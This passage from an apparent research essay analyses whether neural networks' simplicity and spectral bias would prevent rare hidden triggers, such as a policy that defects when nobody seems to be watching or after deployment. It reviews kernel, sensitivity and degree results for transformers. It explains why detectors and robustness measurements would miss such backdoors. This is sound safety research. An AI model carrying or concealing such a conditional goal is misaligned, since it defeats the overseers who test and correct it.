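The same holds for every kernel whose eigenvalues fall as a power of frequency. If they fall like $\kappa^{-2s}$, the squared norm of the bump is of order $w^{m-2s}$, which grows as the bump narrows because the theory requires $s > m/2$. For the neural network Gaussian process, the account of random wide networks that Belrose cited, Holzmüller and Schölpple's result gives $2s = m + 3$ with ReLU units, so the squared norm grows like $1/w^3$. In a Gaussian process, a random function is about $e^{-\|g\|^2/2}$ times as likely to lie near $g$ as near zero, so narrow bumps are improbable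 in that model.

Any function that reaches 1 at some input $x$, including a trigger, has a squared norm of at least $1/k(x,x)$, however few inputs it affects. On bit strings, the sum of absolute Fourier coefficients has a similar lower bound.

These results support the frequency argument, but the penalty they describe is on narrowness, and in high dimensions a rare region need not be narrow. A ball's volume in $m$ dimensions is proportional to the $m$-th power of its radius. In 100 dimensions, a ball with a millionth of a larger ball's volume has $10^{-6/100}$ of its radius, or 87%. The $1/w$ rule therefore penalises a one-in-a-million bump more than a bump that fills the larger ball by a factor of a million in one dimension, a thousand in two, about 4 in ten, and 1.15 in 100. The rule holds only up to constants and is meant for small $w$, so the last figure is a rough guide. It is also unclear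 which $m$ to use for real data, which tend to fill far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates.

The time needed to learn the bump can be split in the same way. Suppose the training inputs are uniform and the examples inside the ball do show the triggered behaviour. The relevant eigenvalue is about $w^{m+1}$, so the time is about

$$\frac{1}{w^m} \cdot \frac{1}{w} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{p} \cdot \frac{1}{w}.$$

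The factor of $1/p$ arises because only a share $p$ of the examples push the output towards the triggered behaviour. The factor of $1/w$ comes from sharpness. For a one-in-a-million trigger in 100 dimensions, rarity contributes a factor of a million and sharpness a factor of about 1.15 (with the same caveat). The kernel model predicts that training would be very slow to pick up such a trigger, but nearly all of the delay comes from the lack of examples.

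Haas and colleagues studied bumps that come from fitting noisy training labels, and asked when a model can fit such labels exactly and still predict well. One way is to add a very narrow spike to a smooth function at each noisy point, since the spikes occupy almost no volume. Standard ReLU kernels do not do this. Haas and colleagues proved that, in any fixed dimension, a function that overfits the noise without being much spikier than the smallest-norm fit keeps a positive excess error however large the dataset gets. With $n$ training examples, each noisy one disturbs the output over at least roughly $1/n$ of the space, so if a fixed share of the examples are noisy, they spoil a fixed share of the space. When the team added a tiny, fast oscillation to the activation function, the networks could fit the noise with narrow spikes and still generalise well.

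So an ordinary wide ReLU network that picks up odd behaviour from one training example will spread it to the surrounding inputs, which makes it easier to find than if it occurred only at an isolated point. But if one example in a million is odd, a region of probability $1/n$ is still a one-in-a-million trigger, and the theorem does not exclude it. Haas and colleagues also could not say how their bound on the error depends on dimension.

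### A threshold far from the centre

A trigger can be rare because its inputs are extreme. Suppose a feature $z$ of the input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a ReLU unit computes $\max(0, z - 5)$. The unit outputs 0 unless $z$ exceeds 5, which happens for about 3 inputs in 10 million, and its slope is never more than 1.

A bump in the middle of the distribution with the same trigger probability would have to be about 0.0000007 wide from edge to edge, with a slope of about 2.8 million. It would be as rare as the other trigger but millions of times as steep.

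The drawback of a gentle threshold is that the unit's output is still small just past the switching point. At slope 1, the output averages only about 0.19 on the inputs that activate the unit, and it exceeds 1 only beyond six standard deviations, which is about one input in a billion. A slope of 5, which is still ordinary for a network, raises the average to about 0.9.

The unit's output is high-frequency relative to its size, even though its slope is gentle everywhere. For normally distributed inputs, the counterparts of parities are the Hermite polynomials, and a function's average squared slope equals the sum of its squared Hermite coefficients, each multiplied by the polynomial's degree. This unit's average squared slope is about 15 times its average squared output, so its mean degree is about 15. As with bit strings, rarity pushes the trigger's contribution to high degrees. A network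 that had to learn the threshold from the data alone would therefore learn it slowly, even though it could represent it with one unit.

The kernel norm is no help in telling this trigger from harmless functions. Rahaman and colleagues showed that a ReLU network's spectrum can fall as slowly as $\kappa^{-2}$ in the direction perpendicular to a kink. Squaring that and dividing by eigenvalues of $\kappa^{-(m+1)}$ gives a sum that behaves like

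$$\int \kappa^{-4}\,\kappa^{m+1}\,d\kappa = \int \kappa^{m-3}\,d\kappa,$$

which is infinite for $m$ of 2 or more. In the infinite-width ReLU model, a single ReLU unit therefore has an infinite norm, whether it responds to half of all inputs or to 3 in 10 million. The model can still approximate the unit as closely as we like, but its norm is clearly not a guide to what a finite network finds hard to represent.

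As with the running example, the trigger is rare only under the stated distribution. If deployment shifts the feature up by five standard deviations, the unit activates on half of all inputs, even though its weights haven't changed. Plausible conditions for a hidden conditional goal, such as unusually strong evidence that nobody is watching, look more like an extreme value of one quantity than a tiny ball in the middle of ordinary inputs.

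### Where training data are sparse

The eigenvalues above are for uniformly distributed training data. Basri and colleagues instead divided a circle into regions, each with its own constant density of training examples. They proved that a wave of frequency $\kappa$ takes time of order $\kappa^2/p^*$ to learn, up to logarithmic factors, where $p^*$ is the lowest density anywhere on the circle. In an experiment with densities in the ratio 1:2:4, a two-layer network's convergence speeds had median ratios of 1:1.96:3.89.

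For higher dimensions, Basri and colleagues ran simulations and conjectured that the convergence time is of order $\kappa^{m+1}/p^*$. When one half of a sphere was sampled 2, 3 and 4 times as densely as the other, the network converged 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99 times as fast on the denser half. They attributed the gap between these speedups and the density ratios to sensitivity to sampling. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) later extended the proof of frequency bias to more general nonuniform data.

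Where examples are few, training is slow to add unusual behaviour and equally slow to correct it, so this result does not count against rare triggers. The rate depends on the density and the frequency, and is the same whether the examples teach cooperation or defection. Until the local examples have had their effect, the output in a sparse region depends mostly on the starting weights and on low-frequency components that the network learned from denser regions. These components may well carry good behaviour into the sparse region, but the learning rate does not guarantee it. Where training has no examples at all, the data never directly correct the output.

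Sparse data also limit sharpness less in high dimensions. Under the conjectured formula, the highest frequency that training can fit in a given time is proportional to the $(m+1)$-th root of the density. In a region with a thousandth of the density, that frequency is about 32 times lower on a circle ($m = 1$), but only about 7% lower for $m = 100$.

### Frequency depends on how we compare inputs

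All these calculations require a distance between inputs, and so does Belrose and Pope's premise that a scheming policy responds to subtle cues. Whether two inputs are close depends on the space used to represent them.

Rahaman and colleagues showed this with a flower-shaped curve in the plane. They defined waves along the curve and trained networks to predict the wave's value from a point's position in the plane. With no petals, the curve was a circle, and the fast waves were hard to learn. With more petals, the same waves became easier to learn because the curve swung in and out, which put points along it farther apart in the plane. A function could oscillate quickly along the curve while the network computing it varied much more slowly across the plane.

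One task was to classify points on a 20-petal curve by whether a wave was above a fixed threshold. The wave oscillated 200 times along the curve. Two networks that differed only in their starting weights were both almost perfectly accurate on the curve, but their predictions differed greatly elsewhere in the plane.

*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, a 2026 analysis of very deep networks with a nearly fixed kernel, describes spectral bias more generally as a bias towards the main patterns of variation in the dataset. These patterns are low-frequency with the usual input features, but in the same theory, other features can make the network learn some higher frequency before the low ones.

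Changing "2030" to "2031" in a language model's raw input might alter only one token in ten thousand. But suppose the model has an internal feature for whether the current date is later than its training data, which it could have learned in order to warn users when its information may be out of date. The two texts could then be far apart along that feature, and a slowly varying function of it would be enough to change the model's behaviour.

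The full function from text to behaviour is still steep at that point, because by the chain rule its slope is the slope of the feature times the slope of the response to the feature. But if ordinary training has already produced the steep feature, a trigger that reuses it only requires the model to learn a gentle response. Theories with a fixed kernel cannot capture this, since their features do not change in training. To apply the frequency argument to a model that learns features, we would have to show that the switch is high-frequency in the space that matters for learning, and we can't tell this from how similar two texts look to a person.

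### The frequency of a function and the frequency of an image

In research on images, "frequency" can also describe a single input. An image is a pattern of brightness across a grid, and we can split that pattern into coarse and fine waves, which are the image's frequency content. This is easy to confuse with the frequency in the frequency argument, which belongs to a function and describes how its output changes from input to input.

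A function can respond to fine patterns in an image and still have a low frequency. For example, a function that adds up an image's pixels with alternating signs, like the squares of a chessboard, responds to the finest pattern an image can contain, but it is linear, so it doesn't oscillate as the image changes. The reverse is also possible. A function that responds only to average brightness, the coarsest property of an image, has a very high frequency if it oscillates a thousand times as the image goes from black to white.

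*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, by Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), examines triggers that attackers add to images, such as a small white square or a faint overlay of another picture, and finds that they leave strong fine-grained traces. A detector that used the images' frequency content caught 98.5% of the triggered ones on average, without knowing the attack in advance. The traces are in the images and come from how people built the triggers, and Zeng and colleagues went on to design effective triggers without them, so the result is not evidence that triggered policies are high-frequency functions.

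The same caution applies to *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, by Ricci, Merger and Goldt. They found that simple image classifiers rely first on the strengths of the waves that make up an image, and only later on how those waves line up, which encodes edges. This is a simplicity bias studied with Fourier methods, but it concerns which properties of an image a network uses first.

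Both kinds of frequency appear in *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021). In one experiment, the team added noise to the training labels that varied as a wave along a chosen direction in the space of images. They kept the wave's function frequency fixed and varied the image frequency of the direction. The networks fitted the noise most readily along directions of low but non-zero image frequency. The team suggests that Basri and colleagues' density result may explain this, because natural images vary most along such directions.

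### Measuring function frequency along paths

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also measured the function frequency of realistic image classifiers. A full Fourier transform would need samples covering the whole space of images, which is infeasible, so they sampled along straight paths, blending one validation image into another in equal steps, typically through 50 to 100 intermediate images. They recorded the classifier's output at each step and calculated what share of the output's Fourier magnitude was above a fixed frequency. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, they averaged this share over 200 pairs of images within each class and 200 for each of the 45 pairs of classes.

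As training went on, the six CIFAR-10 models became smoother along paths within a class and less smooth along paths between classes. This gap in smoothness was larger in more accurate models, and longer training, more data and self-distillation (training a new copy of a model on the old one's predictions) also widened it. So training adds sharp transitions where the labels change. Spectral bias is clearly compatible with sharp boundaries, though a hidden trigger would presumably have much less support from the labels than a boundary between cats and dogs.

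Such measurements would almost certainly miss a rare trigger. The CIFAR-10 paths contain at most about 1.1 million blended images per model. If each image had a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of activating the trigger, as in the running example, we'd expect about one to do so. If that affected one of the 2,000 within-class paths, their average high-frequency share would change by at most 0.0005.

Some triggers can't appear along a straight path between two images unless one of the two already contains them. One example is a trigger that fires when a weighted sum of pixels exceeds a threshold. Along the path, that sum stays between its values at the two ends, so if neither end exceeds the threshold, no image in between does. A white square in the corner can't appear partway either, because a blended pixel is fully white only if it is fully white in both images. A model could therefore respond steeply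 to either trigger without affecting the measured frequency, however many clean images the team used and however finely it divided the paths.

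## What the low-sensitivity findings on transformers establish

Today's language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns a text into a list of vectors, one per token. In a step called *attention*, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. Most of the kernel theorems above concern simpler networks. For transformers, the usual evidence of a bias toward smooth functions comes from studies of sensitivity, mostly average sensitivity.

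On that measure, the running example scores about 0.00004 and the always-cooperate policy scores 0, so a preference for low scores would separate them only if it responded to extremely small differences. We still need to check whether any of these studies measured or proved something stronger.

### Random strings and random networks

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. It reports average sensitivity divided by input length, which is the chance that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the output. Parity scores 1, and a function picked at random from all functions on the same strings scores about one half.

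The first experiments tested untrained networks, mostly on strings of 20 bits. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers' sensitivity scores were heavily skewed towards 0. The LSTMs' scores were higher, though still below one half. With the initial weights used in practice, both kinds of network had low scores, and the transformers' were lower.

The team then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 random 40-bit strings, each labelled by a coin toss, until the networks fitted every label. Such labels contain no pattern, so a network's outputs on all the other strings reflect its own bias. Sensitivity rose during training in both kinds of network but ended much lower in the transformers.

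The running example's average sensitivity, divided by the string length, is about 0.00000004. For strings longer than 10 bits, each network's score was an estimate from 10,000 sampled strings. In the running example, only 21 of the 1,048,576 strings have any sensitivity, so a sample of 10,000 misses all of them about 82% of the time. The estimate is then exactly 0, the same as for the policy that always cooperates.

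Bhattamishra and colleagues use Bayes' rule to connect random networks to trained ones. If two functions fit the training data equally well, the one that random weights produce more often should also be the likelier result of training. Other researchers had earlier found this roughly true in experiments on a range of architectures and datasets. This is the right framing for triggers, because a baseline and its triggered copy fit equally well any data that contain no trigger input. Which of the two is likelier then depends on how often random weights produce each one, and we can't learn that from the spread of average sensitivity over all random networks.

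The bias clearly doesn't stop transformers from learning conditions on a few bits when the training data include examples of them. Given 30,000 examples, they learned the parity of 4 bits out of 40, a function with about 100,000 times the running example's average sensitivity. The LSTMs memorised the training examples and did no better than chance on new ones. With 10% of the labels wrong, transformers still learned arbitrary functions of 5 bits out of 50, on all ten datasets. But only the LSTMs learned the parity of all 40 bits.

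Bhattamishra and colleagues do not think the low-sensitivity bias directly explains these successes. They also report that on two collections of film reviews, the transformers did not consistently converge to low-sensitivity functions as they had on bit strings.

### Disturbing one token of real data

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, extended the measurement to images and text. They define sensitivity as the share of one-token disturbances that change the network's prediction, averaged over positions and training examples. For images, a token is a square patch. They disturbed each token by adding Gaussian noise to the image patch or the text token's vector, because a random replacement token might be very unlike the original.

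| Training data | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 0.0014, 0.0050 | 0.083 (ResNet-18), 0.083 (ConvMixer), 0.37 (DenseNet-121) |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) | 0.0098 | 0.045 (convolutional), 0.051 and 0.056 (fully connected) |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.019 | 0.034 (ConvNeXt) |
| MRPC (pairs of sentences) | 0.001, 0.002 | 0.15 (LSTM) |
| QQP (pairs of questions) | 0.02, 0.03 | 0.09 (LSTM) |

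The rows use different amounts of noise, so only comparisons within a row are informative. Transformers have lower sensitivity in every comparison, by a factor of less than two on ImageNet and more than a hundred in some others. ConvMixer also cuts images into patches but has no attention, and its sensitivity is about the same as ResNet-18's, so patches alone do not explain the difference.

For text, the noise was large. The team rescaled each token's vector so that its coordinates had a variance of about 1, then added noise with a variance of 15. (A variance of 4 gave similar results.) The resulting vector is mostly noise, so the low scores on text mean roughly that a transformer's prediction usually stays the same when any one token is lost. This is robustness to losing information from an ordinary text, whereas a trigger depends on specific information being added.

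One experiment comes closer to testing which of two functions a network learns. Researchers trained a one-layer attention model on artificial data in which two rules predicted the label equally well. One rule used a few telltale tokens, and the majority rule used which of two groups of tokens was more common. In one dataset, the telltale rule had a sensitivity of 0 and the majority rule had 0.29. In another, the telltale rule had 0.034 and the majority rule had 0. Both times, the model learned the rule with zero sensitivity.

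So a bias toward low sensitivity can determine which of two equally accurate rules a model learns. But even the smaller sensitivity gap in the experiment, 0.034 per position, is almost 900,000 times the gap between the running example and its baseline. The experiment provides no evidence that the bias affects which rule a model learns when the difference is that small.

Vasudeva and colleagues also penalised sensitivity directly. They added to the training loss the squared difference between the network's output on each image and its output on the same image with noise added to one random patch. This made the network more robust to blurred and noisy images. But the penalty would not affect a backdoor triggered by a white square unless the noise happened to produce that square.

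The theory starts with one kind of sensitivity and later switches to another. The first part concerns a simplified transformer in the fixed-kernel model. There, a parity on more bits has an eigenvalue no higher than a parity on fewer bits, provided both bit counts are even or both are odd. Within each of these two groups, training therefore fits the low-degree parts of a function at least as fast as the high-degree parts. This favours low average sensitivity, which is the mean degree of a function's Fourier weight.

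The second part is a bound on robustness. Suppose a noisy copy $x'$ keeps each bit of $x$ with probability $\rho$ and redraws it at random otherwise. Then

$$\Pr[f(x) \neq f(x')] \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \rho^{\,s^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the *worst-case* sensitivity, the largest found at any input. (The square comes from Huang's theorem, which bounds a function's degree by $s^2$.) Vasudeva and colleagues combine the two parts to conclude that transformers have low sensitivity and are therefore robust. But the first part puts no limit on $s$, and the experiments estimate an average.

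The running example has $s = 20$. If 1% of bits flip ($\rho = 0.98$), the bound allows the output to change on almost half of all inputs. The actual share, calculated earlier, is below one in 2.6 million. A policy with a worst-case sensitivity of 20 can thus be almost perfectly robust to random noise, so the robustness of real transformers is no evidence that their worst-case sensitivity is low.

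### A trigger that one word sets off

The gap between the average and worst case grows when each position can hold many different tokens. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words could misbehave whenever one particular rare word appears anywhere in a 1,000-word text, and match its baseline on every other text.

If we replace the word at one position in an ordinary text without the trigger word with a random word from the vocabulary, the chance of setting off the trigger is 1 in 50,000. The trigger therefore adds at most 0.00002 to the measured sensitivity, a fiftieth of the smallest score in the table above. Yet putting the rare word at any of the 1,000 positions would set it off. If we instead count the positions where *some* change alters the output, this model scores 1,000 out of 1,000, as high as parity.

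Extending sensitivity from bits to words requires a choice between averaging over a word's possible replacements and taking the worst one. The two methods agree on bit strings, because each bit has only one alternative value, but here their scores differ by a factor of 50,000.

Gaussian noise is even less likely to produce this trigger. In 768 dimensions, a common size for token vectors, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a given vector is typically about 0.04, so noise would practically never match the rare word in a model that identifies words by the direction of their vectors.

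The individual results can still be useful even when the average isn't. Suppose someone tries one random word at every position of 4,000 texts with 50 words each. About four of these 200,000 replacements will set off the trigger. If the baseline's sensitivity is 0.002, those four will be mixed in with about 400 ordinary changes of output, few enough for a person to read through. The method stops working if the trigger needs two rare words side by side, because no single replacement can set it off in an ordinary text that contains neither word. Even an exhaustive one-word search of such texts would find nothing.

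### Why sensitive functions are fragile

Hahn and Rofin explain why transformers have trouble with highly sensitive functions. Attention averages over positions, so a single bit in a long input of length $n$ tends to have an effect of order $1/n$. A transformer can magnify this effect through *layer normalisation*, which divides each vector by the standard deviation of its own coordinates. When that standard deviation is close to zero, the division turns tiny differences into large ones, which Hahn and Rofin call *blowup*. But a small random change to the weights usually moves the standard deviation away from zero, and the magnification disappears. Weight settings that compute very sensitive functions are therefore isolated among settings that compute much less sensitive ones.

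They measure this as *sharpness*, the average squared change in output when all the weights together move a tiny distance in a random direction. For a transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of dimension $d$ and outputs of ±1, they prove that on very long inputs

$$\text{sharpness} \;\geq\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{I[f_n]}{n} \;-\; L\,e^{-\Omega(d)},$$

where $I[f_n]$ is the average sensitivity at length $n$, and the last term is small for wide networks. For parity the ratio is 1, so any transformer that computes it on long inputs sits at a very sharp point. The running example keeps the same 20 named bits as the input grows, so its average sensitivity stays at 0.00004 and the ratio goes to 0. The theorem then gives a lower bound of zero or less, which is empty because sharpness cannot be negative.

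Other rare triggers also change the ratio very little. Adding a trigger of probability $p$ to a baseline with two outputs changes average sensitivity by at most $2np$, and therefore the ratio by at most $2p$. At the running example's probability, the ratio changes by at most 1/524,288, even if the trigger is as jagged as the block-parity one.

A second theorem concerns individual inputs, which seems more promising. Let $H$ be the number of attention heads, the units in each layer that compute attention in parallel. For all but a share $H/n^2$ of inputs,

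$$\frac{s(f,x)}{C\sqrt{n \log n}} \;\leq\; B(x)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B(x^{\oplus i})^2,$$

where $s(f,x)$ is the sensitivity at $x$, $B(x)$ is the blowup there, and $C$ depends on the size of the weights. High sensitivity at an input thus requires large weights, or a large blowup at that input or its neighbours. With 8 heads and 1,000 bits, however, the theorem exempts up to 8 inputs in a million, and the running example's trigger covers fewer than 1 in a million. Every trigger input could be among the exempt ones.

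The exemption shrinks as inputs get longer, and beyond about 2,900 bits it is too small to cover all the inputs of a trigger with this probability. This doesn't affect the running example, which satisfies the inequality without the exemption. The blowup is at least 1 by definition, so the right-hand side is at least 2. At 1,000 bits the square root is about 83, so the inequality allows a sensitivity of 20 unless $C$ is below about 0.12. The exemption matters for the block-parity trigger, whose sensitivity at a trigger input is 1,000.

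In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, sharpness rose with input length for transformers trained on parity. For majority and two simpler functions, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. They also trained transformers on part of a random function's table, showing them 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit strings. When the transformers filled in the rest, the resulting function was less sensitive than the original. This is direct evidence about inputs left out of training, but only about their combined effect on the whole table's average sensitivity. Changing one of the 1,024 entries shifts that average by at most 0.02, compared with an average of about 5 for a random function on 10 bits.

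Parity also stops being difficult if the transformer can write down intermediate results. If it records the parity of the bits read so far, each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded, and they found low sharpness even at lengths of around 300. A language model that reasons in writing could likewise check 20 conditions one at a time. So even a trigger that is too sensitive to compute in one pass might be easy over several steps.

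### Counting the inputs that no flip affects

Rare triggers barely change a function's average sensitivity, so a theorem about the full distribution of sensitivity might be more informative about them. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study a function's *sensitivity profile*, which lists how many strings of each length have sensitivity 0, 1, and so on. The trigger is visible in the running example's profile, which has $2^{980}$ strings with sensitivity 20, $20 \cdot 2^{980}$ with sensitivity 1, and the other 99.998% with sensitivity 0.

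The main theorem, though, can exclude a function only for having too few strings with sensitivity 0. For a transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of dimension $D$ and random weights, Kövér and colleagues prove that with probability 1 the number of such strings is at least

$$n^{\frac{D-1}{2L} - 5}$$

for all sufficiently large $n$. A function that has fewer of them at long lengths corresponds to a set of weights with zero volume, and they call it unlearnable. The bias is genuine, since a Boolean function picked uniformly at random has even one such string only about 63% of the time.

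According to Hahn and Rofin, LLaMA 7B, one of Meta's language models, has 32 layers and vectors of dimension 4,096. For that size the exponent is about 59, so the requirement at 1,000 bits would be about $10^{177}$ strings. The running example has about $10^{301}$. The requirement grows as a power of the input length, while the running example's count grows exponentially.

A policy that defects whenever one particular bit is on has no strings with sensitivity 0, because flipping that bit always changes its action. The theorem therefore excludes this policy, which defects on half of all inputs. It does not exclude a policy that defects only when two particular bits are both on, because a quarter of all strings have both bits off, and no single flip changes the action on those strings. Nor does it exclude a policy with a 20-bit condition, which about one input in a million meets.

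If a trigger occurs in a share $p$ of all $n$-bit strings, the trigger inputs and the strings one bit flip away from them together make up at most a share $(n+1)p$ of all strings. When the baseline policy is constant, every other string has sensitivity 0. With 1,000 bits, a trigger with a probability below 1 in 2,002 therefore leaves more than half of all strings with sensitivity 0.

A trigger can even move a policy out of the theorem's reach. Take the earlier baseline that acts on the parity of the 980 unnamed bits. Every string has sensitivity 980, so the theorem excludes it at long lengths. Now make the policy defect whenever the 20 named bits are all on. In half of the trigger inputs, parity already called for defection, and there no single flip changes anything. That makes $2^{979}$ strings with sensitivity 0, far more than the theorem requires. The theorem excludes the baseline but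 not its triggered copy. (It doesn't follow that the triggered copy is easier to learn, because Kövér and colleagues prove nothing about functions that pass the test.)

"Unlearnable" also has a narrow meaning here. The proof concerns random weights, and extending it to trained networks relies on the Bayesian picture of training. The result applies only to strings beyond some unspecified length. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn to copy the first bit of moderately long strings, even though this function is on their unlearnable list.

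A separate result covers layer normalisation as it is used in practice, where software adds a positive constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The theorem above assumes $\varepsilon = 0$. With $\varepsilon > 0$, the blowup is bounded, and flipping any one bit changes the final output by at most a constant divided by $n$. If the outputs for "cooperate" and "defect" must stay a fixed distance apart, then on long enough inputs the transformer cannot compute any function that changes its answer.

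This excludes rare triggers, but it also excludes majority, copying one bit and every other policy that responds to its input at all. It therefore gives no reason to expect the baseline rather than its triggered copy, unless the baseline ignores its input. The proof also requires extremely long inputs. Each layer's blowup can be as large as $1 + 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, a common setting, and 32 layers, the product is about $10^{80}$, and the bound on the effect of a flip contains two such products. If the other constants are of ordinary size, the proof guarantees failure only for inputs longer than about $10^{160}$ bits.

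Limits of the $1/n$ kind also assume that the vectors entering the network have bounded size. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) construct a four-layer transformer with no layer normalisation that computes parity at every length. The vectors it uses to mark each token's position keep growing along the input. They also prove that a one-layer transformer has average sensitivity of at most $\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors, so it cannot compute parity.

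One layer is enough for the running example. The network can attend almost entirely to the 20 named positions, average their bits, and defect if the average exceeds 0.975. The average is about 1 when all 20 bits are on and about 0.95 when only 19 are.

### Noise on every token at once

Noise stability, which Haris and colleagues prefer to average sensitivity, has an exact definition for real-valued inputs. Let $X$ be an input whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables, let $Z$ be a second such input, and let $Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$ be the noisy copy. Then

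$$\text{Stab}_\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)f(Y)] = \sum_{j} \rho^{\,j}\, W^j[f],$$

where $W^j[f]$ is the function's weight on Hermite polynomials of degree $j$. Noise shrinks the contribution of degree $j$ by a factor of $\rho^j$, so a function that stays stable cannot have much weight at high degrees. If the stability is at least $1-\delta$ times the total weight, then at most a share $\delta/(1-\rho^t)$ of the weight is at degree $t$ or above. (The published lemma solves this for $t$ using a logarithm to base $1/\rho$, which gives a negative degree. The base should be $\rho$.)

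This inequality gives the team's bounds on the weight of four language models at degrees of about 15 and above, for inputs of 256 tokens. The caption of their results labels the numbers as percentages, but their definition of concentration uses fractions, so the true bounds might be a hundred times tighter than they look. A trigger of probability $p$ on a constant baseline has a total non-constant weight of less than $4p$, so it satisfies any bound of at least $4p$, whatever its shape.

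| Model | Published bound | Trigger that always fits, if a fraction | Trigger that always fits, if a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 1 in 255 | 1 in 25,500 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |

The running example's trigger is rare enough even on the stricter reading. However, the probabilities in the table are for Gaussian noise inputs, not texts. A trigger that depends on a particular phrase might almost never occur in such noise and still be common in conversation.

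Noise on the whole input produces the one-word trigger more often than single replacements do. If random words replace half of a 256-word text, the rare word appears in about one in 390 noisy copies. Haris and colleagues use a similar procedure in training, replacing many tokens at random and penalizing the model when its output changes. Such a penalty would slightly discourage a one-word trigger and have almost no effect on one that needs a longer phrase.

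They also measured how strongly each of the 256 positions influences the output of GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa. Between 5 and 10 positions accounted for a large share of the total influence, though every position had some. These measurements are also averages, so a position that matters only when a rare word appears there, once in a million inputs, can look unimportant.

### When the bias picks the wrong function

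Peters and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that this bias can decide what a transformer learns, in a case where the bias does harm. They tried to teach transformers a function using strings in which some bits had been flipped at random, with labels computed from the original strings. For each of 3,200 random functions of 5 to 8 bits, they also worked out the best possible predictor for the noisy strings, and its average sensitivity was never higher than the original function's. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on new noisy strings but usually failed to learn the original function.

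The team then chose a target function for which a much less sensitive alternative was almost as accurate on noisy strings. The transformers learned the alternative. When the team added a loss term that rewards higher average sensitivity, the transformers learned the target function, but only if the term had about the right strength. (The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this term as a penalty on high sensitivity.) Changing only the preference for low sensitivity changed the outcome, so that preference was evidently the cause. As in Vasudeva and colleagues' artificial data, the two functions differed greatly in average sensitivity.

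Noise of this kind would make the triggered behaviour in the running example harder to learn, even if the training data showed it. Suppose all 20 named bits are on in a noisy string. If each bit had a 5% chance of flipping, the chance that all 20 were on originally is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, so the best guess is "cooperate". Once the flip rate exceeds about 3.4%, the best predictor for noisy strings always cooperates. A network that learned this predictor would lose the triggered behaviour even without a simplicity bias.

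This supports the frequency argument's conclusion in one setting, where the trigger is in the data and noise blurs the cues. But the calculation is the same whatever the exceptional action is. If a policy should stop its task only when all 20 warning signs are present, the same noise would remove that safety stop.

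## Triggers that training never tests

How much a simplicity bias matters for a trigger depends on whether the training data contains triggered inputs and, if so, which behaviour training rewards on them.

If trigger inputs appear in the training data and the bad behaviour is rewarded on them, training directly pushes the network to learn the trigger. People plant backdoors this way. A bias toward smooth functions can delay this learning, but we've seen that transformers learn conditions that depend on a few bits when they get enough examples.

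If trigger inputs appear in training and training rewards good behaviour on them, the triggered policy has a higher loss than its baseline, though only slightly higher when the trigger is rare. Ten million random strings contain about ten inputs that set off the running example. Correcting those ten errors may narrow the trigger instead of removing it. About one of the 980 unnamed bits should be off in all ten inputs by chance, and a policy that requires this bit to be on as a 21st condition fits the data perfectly.

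In the third case, triggered inputs never appear in training. The baseline and its triggered copy give the same output on every training input, so they have exactly the same loss and only the bias can favour one over the other. Triggered inputs can be absent by chance, since a million random strings have about a 39% chance of containing none, or because the condition doesn't exist yet during training. Hidden conditional goals mainly belong to this case, because the AI is usually described as waiting for a real opportunity that its developers never included in training.

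This is also where the frequency argument is strongest. The running example's average sensitivity is only 0.00004 higher than its baseline's, but if the two policies are otherwise tied, even that difference could decide between them.

### The lowest-degree function that fits

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) trained networks on every input outside a held-out region, then checked what the networks had learned inside that region. Many functions fit such data perfectly, and the team found that several kinds of network learn the one with the lowest *degree profile*.

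A function's degree profile lists its Fourier weight at each degree, starting from the highest. Of two functions, the one with less weight at the highest degree where they differ has the lower profile. Exactly one function that fits the data has the lowest profile, because averaging two different functions that tied for lowest would give a lower one. Abbe and colleagues call this function the *min-degree interpolator*.

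Suppose training leaves out every input on which all 20 named bits are on, and the correct action on every other input is "cooperate". The policy that always cooperates and the triggered policy both fit the training data, but the first has degree 0 and the second has degree 20. The triggered policy's weight at degree 20 is only about $4 \times 10^{-12}$, but the rule still rejects it because the policy that always cooperates has no weight at that degree.

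This also works for more complicated baselines, as long as they ignore the 20 named bits. Changing such a baseline only on triggered inputs always adds weight to some parity that includes all 20 named bits, where the baseline has no weight. The weight at every degree above that parity's degree stays the same. The profile therefore distinguishes the changed policy from the baseline, even though the two may have the same degree.

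*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the rule also ignores any bit that never varies in training. If one bit recorded whether the model had been deployed, and it was off throughout training, a network that followed the rule would act the same after deployment as before.

### Why a network might follow the rule

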